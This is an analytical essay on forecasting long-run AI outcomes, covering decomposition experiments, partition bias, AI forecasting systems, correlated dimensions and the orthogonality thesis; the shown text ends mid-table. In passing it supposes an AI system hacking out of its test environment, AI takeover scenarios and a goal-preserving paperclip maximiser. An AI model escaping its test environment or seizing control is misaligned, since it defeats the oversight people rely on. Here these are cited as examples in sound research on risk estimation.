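The slow scenario requires AI to complete about half of eight-hour coding jobs. AI had met this condition by December 2026, when agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May METR found a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, with 80 percent success. That success rate is harder to reach than the slow scenario's roughly 50 percent on tasks of the same length. The median expert had expected AI to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

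AI's physical abilities had lagged behind. The moderate scenario requires robots that wash dishes as fast as people and robotaxis that can drive anywhere a person can, and AI had met neither condition. The rapid scenario requires robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios assume that mental and physical abilities improve roughly together, but they have not. A panel member asked in December 2026 which scenario fits best would have to decide how much coding skill makes up for a slow dishwashing robot. Separate scenarios for mental work and robotics would avoid this problem, but with three states for each, there would be nine combinations to forecast.

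Forecasters have been revising their expectations upwards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress may therefore be too low, at least for mental work.

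Raising the chance of rapid progress would change the economists' growth forecast only a little. If they gave rapid progress a 50 percent chance, moderate progress 40 percent and slow progress 10 percent, and kept their conditional forecasts, they would expect growth of 0.5 × 3.3 + 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 2.9 percent instead of 2.5. Karger and colleagues saw something similar when they compared their survey with the panel's answers from February 2026. Panel members thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

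The risk forecasts are more sensitive. In the two-scenario calculation for 2050, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent doubles the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, from 2 to 4 percent.

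## Experiments on whether splitting a question improves the estimate

Every way of splitting the future assumes that people can judge the parts of a question better than the whole. Nobody can check this yet for forecasts about 2100, but since the 1970s psychologists have tested it with questions whose answers they could look up. They ask some people for the answer directly, ask others for the parts, and compare the errors.

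### Estimating numbers piece by piece

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) argue in *Judgmental Decomposition* that people often know more than they think. Their example is estimating how many copies a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell. Most people would say they have no idea, yet they would be confident that the answer is between 1,000 and 100 million. To use that knowledge, someone could multiply the number of households by the share that keep exotic animals and by the share of those that would subscribe.

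MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either whole or in parts. They measured error as a ratio, so an error of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low. The table gives the average errors.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error when estimated whole | Error when estimated in parts |
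|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
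| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong predicted that splitting would help with very large, unfamiliar numbers, which people find hard to picture. Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. The median improvement was about fourfold. They report a typical gain of 20-fold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other instead of dividing them. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. The worst case was immigration from Argentina, where people who estimated the parts were typically wrong by a factor of almost 50.

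They found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment. Splitting cut the typical error from 99 to 3 for six large quantities that people disagreed about, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five that were more familiar.

Splitting a question can make the estimate worse because errors in the parts multiply. In the immigration question, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole. The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of 10, compared with about 140 for the recombined estimates. One of the parts was the US population, and even there the typical person was wrong by a factor of two. Errors partly cancel when they go in opposite directions, but otherwise they build up. Two estimates each 20 percent too high give a product 44 percent too high, and six give a product about three times the true value.

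MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting only if the quantity is both very uncertain and probably extreme, and only if people agree more about the parts than about the whole. Forecasters can check how much they agree without knowing the answer. The worried and sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study nearly agreed about how capable AI would become but not about its goals or society's response, so it is unclear whether splitting their question would help. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying from botulism, as another kind of extreme value, but they tested only large numbers.

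### From numbers to probabilities

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) asked people for probability distributions, which are closer to what forecasters of AI provide. For each of a set of quantities from an almanac, people gave five points on a distribution, including a low value that they thought the true figure had only a 1 percent chance of falling below and a high value that it had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. One group did this for the quantity itself, a second did it for parts that the researchers had chosen, and a third did it for parts they chose themselves.

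Splitting had no significant effect on accuracy and didn't significantly improve *calibration*, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched how often the true values fell within the estimated ranges. People who chose their own parts did no better or worse than those who received them. Splitting mainly changed the direction of the errors. People who estimated the whole tended to guess too low, often with the truth above their highest value, while people who estimated parts tended to guess too high, often with the truth below their lowest value.

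MacGregor and Armstrong note that the people in this experiment found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. That wasn't enough to make their final answers more accurate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's own experiment, people who estimated in parts were somewhat less overconfident. They expected 33 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, and 9 percent were. People who estimated the whole expected 39 percent, and 11 percent were. Splitting prevented some very large errors but didn't produce more answers that were nearly right.

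*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports a more encouraging result from two experiments on 32 general-knowledge questions. Graduate business students estimated the probability of an answer once assuming that a related event was true and once assuming it was false. The researchers then combined the estimates mathematically. The combined estimates were more accurate than direct estimates of the same probabilities, and more consistent when students answered the same questions again.

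*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a mathematical treatment of how random error in the parts affects the combined estimate. For an event A and a related event B, the combined estimate is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so random errors can cancel. Suppose B has a 50 percent chance, the true conditional probabilities are 20 points apart, and each of the three estimates has an independent random error of typically 10 points. The errors in the conditional probabilities contribute 5 points each and the error in P(B) contributes 2, so the typical error in the result is √(5² + 5² + 2²) = 7.3 points. A direct estimate with the same random error would typically be off by 10 points. The advantage disappears if the same mistake affects both conditional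 estimates, for example if someone overestimates the risk from AI in fast and slow futures alike.

A chain of premises multiplies its estimates instead of averaging them, so this success supports chains less directly than it supports splitting a forecast by scenario. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a literature review that found only a few comparisons between people who split a forecast and a control group who didn't. In one of them, people extended a series of past data into the future and did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately.

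### Longer descriptions seem more likely

The way a question lists the parts can change the answer, even if the parts and the whole describe exactly the same event. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

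s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The crucial assumption is that "unpacking" a description into its parts can increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. For example, people thought it more likely that someone had died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Doctors made the same kind of error when judging a medical case.

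One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

For example, suppose a survey asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. If the only answers are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they have supports of 1 and 9 (all numbers here are invented). The survey could instead divide "catastrophe" into a takeover by AI systems (0.6), an engineered pandemic (0.5), a war that AI sets off (0.4) and anything else (0.3). It could also divide "no catastrophe" into futures where alignment works (5), AI progress stalls (3), governments ban dangerous systems (2) or something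 else prevents disaster (4).

| Description of catastrophe | Description of no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| Four routes | Whole | 1.8 / 10.8 = 17% |
| Whole | Four routes | 1 / 15 = 7% |
| Four routes | Four routes | 1.8 / 15.8 = 11% |

Whoever writes the question can therefore raise or lower the answer without adding any evidence. In this example, describing both sides in similar detail removes most of the distortion. A chain of premises resembles the third row, because it makes the forecaster imagine several ways a disaster might not happen. This could lower the estimate on top of any errors from the multiple-stage fallacy.

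The effect also depends on the evidence people see. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, study how people's probabilities for competing explanations add up to a larger total when the evidence fits all of them well. An AI system caught hacking out of its test environment might seem to support a takeover, a cyberwar and a criminal attack, and a forecaster who judged each of these separately could raise all three too much. Unpacking can also lower an estimate when the listed examples are untypical, so a survey that illustrated "catastrophe" with only far-fetched routes might make it seem less likely.

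### The pull towards equal probabilities

People also tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen call this *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. In five studies, they found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

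One simple model treats a person's answer as a weighted average of their real belief and an equal split. If w is the weight on the equal split, then

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (categories that count as the event / all categories).

For illustration, suppose a forecaster believes that AI systems have a 10 percent chance of taking control from humans, and w is 30 percent. The answer then depends on the list of outcomes in the survey:

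| Outcomes listed | Equal-split share for takeover | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover; no takeover | 50% | 22% |
| Sudden takeover by one system; sudden takeover by many; gradual takeover; no takeover | 75% | 29.5% |
| Takeover; humans share power widely; a few humans rule; rival states share power | 25% | 14.5% |

The forecaster's belief is the same in each row, but the second list gives takeover twice the probability that the third does. A published set of scenarios influences estimates in the same way if readers treat it as a list of categories.

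Researchers can estimate the distortion by showing different lists to randomly chosen groups. In the example, the answers to the second and third lists differ by 15 points and the lists' equal-split shares differ by 50 points, so w = 15/50 = 30 percent. Solving the formula for the belief gives (14.5 − 0.3 × 25) / 0.7 = 10 percent.

Earlier questions can also distort answers. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's answer as a mixture of their underlying probability, the influence of the categories and two anchors from their earlier answers. Such anchoring could affect surveys that ask about the same risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's answers still depended on the categories when they gave lower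 and upper limits instead of single probabilities.

The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance when it was one of three scenarios. If w, the weight on an even split across the scenarios, were 20 percent, their real belief would be (14 − 0.2 × 33.3) / 0.8, or about 9 percent. Adding a fourth scenario in which progress stops, as Bouchard suggested, would lower their answer to about 12 percent even if their belief stayed the same. The correction only recovers what the economists believed, and since most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, the corrected figure might be further from the truth than the original.

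### What forecasters write down

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether accurate human forecasters split their questions. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, they used an AI model to score 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. They looked for 60 patterns of reasoning, including a "Fermi breakdown", an estimate built up from parts.

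The pattern appeared in fewer than 1 percent of explanations, so the researchers dropped it from the analysis, as they had planned to do with any rare pattern. The study therefore can't show whether splitting helped. Forecasters may have split questions more often than this, because half of the explanations were 35 words or fewer and people may have worked through the parts without writing them down. Structured analysis in general was associated with greater accuracy, but that may be because better forecasters are more likely to write that way.

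### AI systems that split questions

AI systems can forecast hundreds of questions under different instructions, which makes this kind of experiment much cheaper. Some developers already build splitting into their systems. For example, *ForecastCompass* (2026) prompts the model to divide each question into at most five factors and to name a reasoning error to avoid for each.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions about events in December 2024. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

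Telling the models to split the event into parts made the score worse by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate made it worse by 0.008. Telling them to split the time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster adjusts a starting probability for each piece of evidence, made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. Forecasts under that prompt were an average of 20 points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 under the plain prompt, so the models may have become more confident without knowing more. These models are far weaker than today's, and the plain prompt gave them only the question, with no recent news.

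Splitting looked better in a system that also did research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to answer the main question. This improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions to check for luck, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4 percent of the samples.

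The comparison isn't a clean test of splitting, because the system with subquestions also received more research, most of it two days newer. The researchers separated the score into calibration and the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the ability to tell events apart got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. We would expect the extra research to help mainly with telling events apart, so these results give some reason to credit the subquestions for the improvement, although both figures are noisy with only 500 questions.

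Splitting also requires choosing the right subquestions, and AI systems have been weak at this. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model had to propose a subquestion that would be answered within a particular 30-day window. The study then measured how far the market's probability moved when the answer arrived, using the same measure of information as the conditional trees study. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the most informative moment, chosen in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random.

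Small differences in a subquestion's wording mattered a great deal. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's subquestion was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when they did. Another model's was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. The charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits.

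Knowing the answers to good subquestions did improve forecasts. When the researchers gave three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's subquestions, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But a real forecaster wouldn't have those answers yet, so the test doesn't show that thinking about the subquestions in advance improves a forecast. More capable models wrote much better subquestions, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than those in the test.

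A model also can't reliably predict what its own forecasts will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models in advance which subquestions would divide their forecasts, then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for the factual questions on which they differed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. For one basketball game, a model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws, but they differed on whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used, so missing information can't explain the failure.

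Disagreement between forecasts is an imperfect guide to which questions matter to the outcome, since every forecast could make the same mistake about something important. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing dimensions by asking a forecaster, human or AI, to list what matters before working through the problem. Reading a single finished forecast revealed more of the disagreements than asking in advance, but still missed many.

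### Questions without feedback

The experiments used almanac facts or events that would be settled within months, so researchers could check the estimates against the answers and discover, for example, that splitting had made people worse at estimating immigration from Argentina. A forecast about who will hold power in 2100 can't yet be checked this way. Small improvements are hard to detect even when answers come quickly. Bosse and colleagues found a gain of 0.009 across 500 questions and still couldn't rule out luck. Long-run AI forecasts can be scored against only one future, which today's forecasters may never see.

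The parts also differ in how much people know about them. Someone who splits a question about car accidents can use facts they roughly know, but forecasters have no such facts about whether safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Some parts of the long-run question do resemble the successful cases, such as the cost of running an AI system, which depends on measurable prices and quantities. Splitting should help more with these than with premises about how societies or superhuman systems will behave.

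The two biases probably carry over to long-run AI forecasts better than the gains in accuracy do. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge weakens the pull towards equal probabilities, and nobody has much knowledge of the world after superintelligence. Researchers can also measure these biases without waiting for the outcome, by showing two random groups different descriptions of the same futures and checking whether their average answers differ. Even if the groups agree, both could be wrong about 2100.

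## When dimensions depend on each other

A forecaster can judge every part of a question perfectly and still get the whole wrong. Suppose three dimensions of the future each have a 50 percent chance of going well. If they are independent, all three go well in 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of futures. Now suppose the world also has a background state that nobody listed as a dimension, and that it is equally likely to be good or bad. Each dimension has a 90 percent chance of going well in the good state and a 10 percent chance in the bad one. That still averages 50 percent per dimension, but the chance that all three go well is

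0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5 percent.

All three also go badly in 36.5 percent of futures. That leaves 27 percent for mixed results, compared with 75 percent if the dimensions are independent. The size of the error depends on how strongly the background state affects each dimension and on how many dimensions there are:

| Chance that each goes well, in good and bad states | All three go well | All ten go well |
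|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (independent) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 70% and 30% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| 80% and 20% | 26% | 5.4% |
| 90% and 10% | 36.5% | 17.4% |

A weak common cause barely changes the answer when there are three dimensions. With ten, even the weakest one in the table triples the answer, and the strongest multiplies it by about 180.

### How dimensions become connected

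The capability of AI models is a *common cause* of this kind. A model that helps an attacker write malicious software will probably also help hide it from security tools, so the steps of an attack tend to succeed or fail together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current risk models nonetheless assume that their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this. They assume it partly because of the work involved in checking which parameters are related. Five parameters have 10 pairs to check, and ten have 45.

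One dimension can also *cause* another. Automation could itself concentrate power by making governments and companies less dependent on workers. But a single company with a runaway lead in AI research might cause both. Suppose power ends up in few hands in 60 percent of futures where AI replaces most workers and in 30 percent of the others. Both explanations fit these figures, but a law that kept people in their jobs would make concentrated power less likely if automation is the cause, and would do little if the cause is the company's lead.

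*Feedback* occurs when the influence runs both ways. A 2026 map of how AI could concentrate power takes its four dimensions from the sociologist Michael Mann, who divided the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. Economic, military and ideological power all affect political power. For example, the owners of AI companies can fund politicians, a commander of loyal drones can threaten a government, and whoever runs the most persuasive AI systems can influence voters. Political power in turn affects economic and military power, because governments set taxes, award contracts and command armies.

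In a simple model of feedback, each extra unit of economic power brings a group *a* units of political power, and each extra unit of political power brings it *a* units of economic power. If the group gains one unit of economic power from outside, its total economic gain after all the rounds of feedback is 1/(1 − a²) units. With a = 0.5, that is 1.33 units, so an estimate that ignored the feedback would be a quarter too low. With a = 0.9, it is 5.3 units. If *a* reaches 1, the total grows without limit.

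Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes a similar loop in which organisations ask AI for advice on problems so complex that they can't check the answers. Because they don't notice the errors, they trust the AI more, supervise it less and use it for more decisions. Pilditch argues that harm that seems to grow in proportion to use can therefore accelerate. Feedback can also be stabilising. When attackers use AI to find new methods, defenders adapt, so a model that includes only the attackers will exaggerate the damage.

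One action can affect several dimensions. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that disruptions to the chip supply in the game slowed AI progress without stopping it, and also made the world less stable. Suppose a blockade raised the chance that humans keep control of AI from 70 to 80 percent but lowered the chance of avoiding a major war from 90 to 75 percent. If the two are otherwise independent, the chance of achieving both falls from 63 to 60 percent, though a forecaster who studied only control would count the blockade as an improvement.

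The order of events can matter as much as whether they happen. In the game, good outcomes often required the US and China to have agreed to respect each other's autonomy by the time someone built radically transformative AI. A grid that separates futures only by whether there is an agreement by 2100 puts a treaty signed a year before that AI is built in the same category as one signed ten years after. Suppose an agreement is certain to come within ten years and transformative AI within three, with every date in each period equally likely. The agreement then comes first in only 15 percent of futures.

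Finally, *definitions can overlap*. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks described by researchers, contains many overlapping entries. If one entry covers cyberattacks and another covers attacks on power grids, a hack that shuts down a grid belongs in both. Evidence about the world can't separate dimensions whose definitions overlap, so someone has to rewrite the definitions.

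### Simon's rooms and cubicles

Everything is connected to some extent, so the practical question is when the connections are weak enough to ignore. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He illustrates why separate parts are useful with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying combinations at random would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a person can solve one dial at a time and open the safe in about 500 attempts in total.

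Studying the future one dimension at a time only works if the best state of each dimension doesn't depend on the others. This condition often fails for AI. For example, giving everyone access to powerful AI might be excellent if the systems are safe and hard to misuse, but disastrous if they are not.

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. Suppose that the differences within a room halve every hour, while those between rooms halve every 25 hours. After five hours, 3 percent of the differences within a room remain, compared with 87 percent of the differences between rooms. After just over five days, the differences between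 rooms have also fallen to 3 percent.

As a result, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, so someone could predict the temperature a room settles at from its own cubicles alone. In the long run, each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperature of the whole building will change.

Simon thinks most complex systems, including societies, have this structure. Departments in an organisation work like rooms, because people deal mostly with others in their own department. The price of a product depends mainly on a few other products and on overall economic conditions. But Simon admits that we may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on the 1962 essay and Simon's later work, points out that non-linearity is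 another difficulty. If small differences can have large effects, even a weak link between two parts may matter a great deal.

### Do AI futures meet the condition?

Some links between dimensions of the future look weak at present. In Mann's scheme, a senior FBI official has a lot of political power but would struggle to become very rich or famous. Experts expect about the same life satisfaction in 2040 whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Someone could probably study AI's effect on music over a few years without knowing much about its effect on naval strategy.

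Forecasts about 2100, however, concern the long run, when even weak links have had time to affect the outcome. Simon's second result could still help. To predict who will hold political power, a forecaster might need to know how concentrated wealth is but not which companies own which factories. That would justify summarising a complicated part of the world as a single dimension, but not treating that dimension as independent of the others.

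AI might also weaken the barriers between economic, military and political power. Leaders who wanted to turn money into military or political power used to need the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay them. Obedient AI agents would remove much of this resistance. In the building, this would be like having weaker walls. If differences between rooms halved every two hours instead of every 25, only 18 percent of them would remain after five hours, so there would be no long period in which each room had settled but the rooms still differed.

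Faster change shortens the short run even if the walls stay just as thick. If heat moved ten times as quickly everywhere, the rooms would reach the same temperature in about 12 hours instead of five days. Similarly, if AI compresses decades of economic and political change into a few years, a forecaster can safely study dimensions separately for a few years at most.

Simon also made an exception for consumers, whose spending strongly affects most industries. General-purpose AI could play a similar role, since research, warfare, media and government might all come to depend on the same few models. The condition probably holds for some narrow questions over a few years but looks doubtful for the dimensions that matter most in the long run, such as who holds power and whether anyone can change course. Nobody has measured the links well enough to settle this. Researchers could start with a cross-impact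 analysis of experts' estimates to get a rough version of Simon's table of heat flows.

### Can intelligence and goals vary independently?

The best-known claim that two dimensions of AI are separate is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes his wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." An agent pursues final goals for their own sake, and instrumental goals only as steps towards final goals. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

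The thesis matters because developers could worry less about what a superintelligence would want if greater intelligence reliably brought better goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis to David Hume's argument that reason serves our passions and can't produce them. On this view, AI systems won't develop good goals just by becoming smarter.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a superintelligence would need *general* intelligence, the ability to exceed people in virtually every area. But only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, can plausibly go with any goal. A generally intelligent machine would also exceed us in ethical reasoning, so it should be able to see that paperclips aren't worth killing everyone for.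 In effect, they claim that intelligence and goals overlap by definition.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them, because it would judge any alternative by its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. It could understand that killing people violates the Ten Commandments without caring about the Ten Commandments.

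Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It threatens to destroy paperclips unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a strong thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in at least one environment. The captured AI is a counterexample only to the strong thesis.

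Häggström also concedes that the reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. That assumption could be false if an objectively correct morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. All three claims are philosophically contested, and Häggström doubts the combination but doesn't rule it out. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the correct morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might convert human bodies into something that experiences more pleasure per kilogram.

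Between these extremes, intelligence might limit a system's goals without determining them. Häggström treats a system's goal as something that could move over time and eventually settle. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle almost anywhere, while the objective morality just described implies that it would settle in one place. If there were a handful of possible end points, developers would have some choice, and alignment research would aim to start a system where its goal would drift towards a good one.

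Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. Values also help a mind work out which facts and consequences are relevant. No physical computer could evaluate every outcome of every action, so an intelligence without such values couldn't cope in the real world. Heylighen therefore thinks the real challenge is to make language models apply the ethics they have learned.

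This is a better argument about how people build AI now than about what is possible. A system might learn what people consider relevant and use that knowledge for other ends, as a fraudster uses knowledge of what victims care about. Like people, it could also pursue a harmful goal without evaluating every outcome.

### Can vary and will vary

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence and goals may still depend on each other in the minds people build. The thesis is about which minds could exist, but a forecaster needs to know which ones people will build. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that we shouldn't expect people to build something just because it is possible.

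For example, suppose half of all AI systems are highly capable, and 5 percent of these and 20 percent of the others have harmful goals. Every combination of capability and goals exists, but a highly capable system is only a quarter as likely as a less capable one to have harmful goals. The percentages could just as easily be reversed. Orthogonality requires only that every combination be possible, so it is compatible with both cases, and a forecaster has to look at the systems that training produces to find out which one holds.

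Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 language models survey-style questions, querying each model 150,000 times. They compared the answers on ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, whom they sorted into five types. They conclude that advanced models cluster around a narrow set of values, while smaller ones vary more. Nine of the 12 leading closed-source models in their main comparison are closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", a type that values excitement, power and independence and includes only about a tenth of people.

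However, six of those nine models come from one company, OpenAI, and only three of the six models from other companies are closest to that type. The models also differ greatly in how far their values are from the human average. On the study's scale, a typical person is 0.53 away, Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.61, GPT-5 is 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51. Zhang and colleagues find that *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, shifts the values of every model family they tested, but in different directions. It moved the values of early versions of Meta's Llama well off the direction of human values, and those of Alibaba's Qwen almost straight towards them. A model's values therefore depend more on how its developer trains it than on its size.

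*Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of 16 models, also finds no simple link between a model's capability and the coherence of its values. Earlier research had claimed that more capable models have more coherent values. One test checks whether a model's preferences move steadily in one direction as a quantity in the question changes. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25 percent of the time, the middle one 54 percent and the largest 41 percent. The researchers suspect that training small models on the outputs of larger ones might itself make the small models' values more coherent.

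Both studies measure how AI systems answer questions, which may be a poor guide to what a system would do with real power. They still suggest that capability and values could become related without either causing the other, because the developer determines both. If the company with the most capable systems also trains them in an unusual way, the most capable AI will have unusual values, even if other combinations of capability and values are possible, as the orthogonality thesis holds.

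### Conditioning, redrawing and merging

A forecaster who knows the common cause can *condition* on it. In the opening example, the three dimensions are independent once the background state is known, so 0.9³ and 0.1³ are both correct. But someone has to identify the cause and say how strong it is, and people may do this badly. Pilditch cites experiments in which people sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how much pieces of evidence depended on each other.

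Conditioning can also change a forecaster's mind. In an example from Molly, an expert raises a forecast from 10 to 13 percent after considering a related development. Molly treats such a change as a sign that the development is informative.

Another remedy is to *redefine* a dimension. Häggström answers Müller and Cannon partly by treating all intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so that intelligence no longer overlaps with ethics by definition. But anyone who uses this narrower definition has to show that a machine that is intelligent in this sense could escape human control. Häggström thinks it could, because every ability that would help it escape is also an ability to achieve goals.

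When dimensions almost always move together, the simplest remedy is to merge them. Molly describes two people with different views of how governments would handle each of two crises. One sees both questions as tests of "institutional competence", so the second question adds almost nothing. The other person thinks a government could handle one crisis well and the other badly, so they need both questions.

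Merging dimensions loses detail. With a strong background state, a forecaster could replace the three dimensions in the opening example with one that has three states: all good (36.5 percent), all bad (36.5 percent) and mixed (27 percent). This reduces eight scenarios to three, but the mixed state combines six very different futures. In one, humans might keep control of AI while a few people hold all the power, and in another, power might be widely shared among AI systems that humans no longer control.

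### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from the variables it directly depends on. Each node has a table with the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of those variables. Multiplying the entries that match a scenario, one from each table, gives the scenario's probability.

For example, the speed of AI progress could affect whether humans keep control of AI and whether power is widely shared, and these two could together determine whether people can later revise the arrangements. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the other probabilities are as follows:

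| Variable | Depends on | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Speed | 70% if fast, 90% if slow |
| Power widely shared | Speed | 20% if fast, 40% if slow |
| Revisable later | Control and sharing | 75% with both, 40% with control only, 20% with sharing only, 5% with neither |

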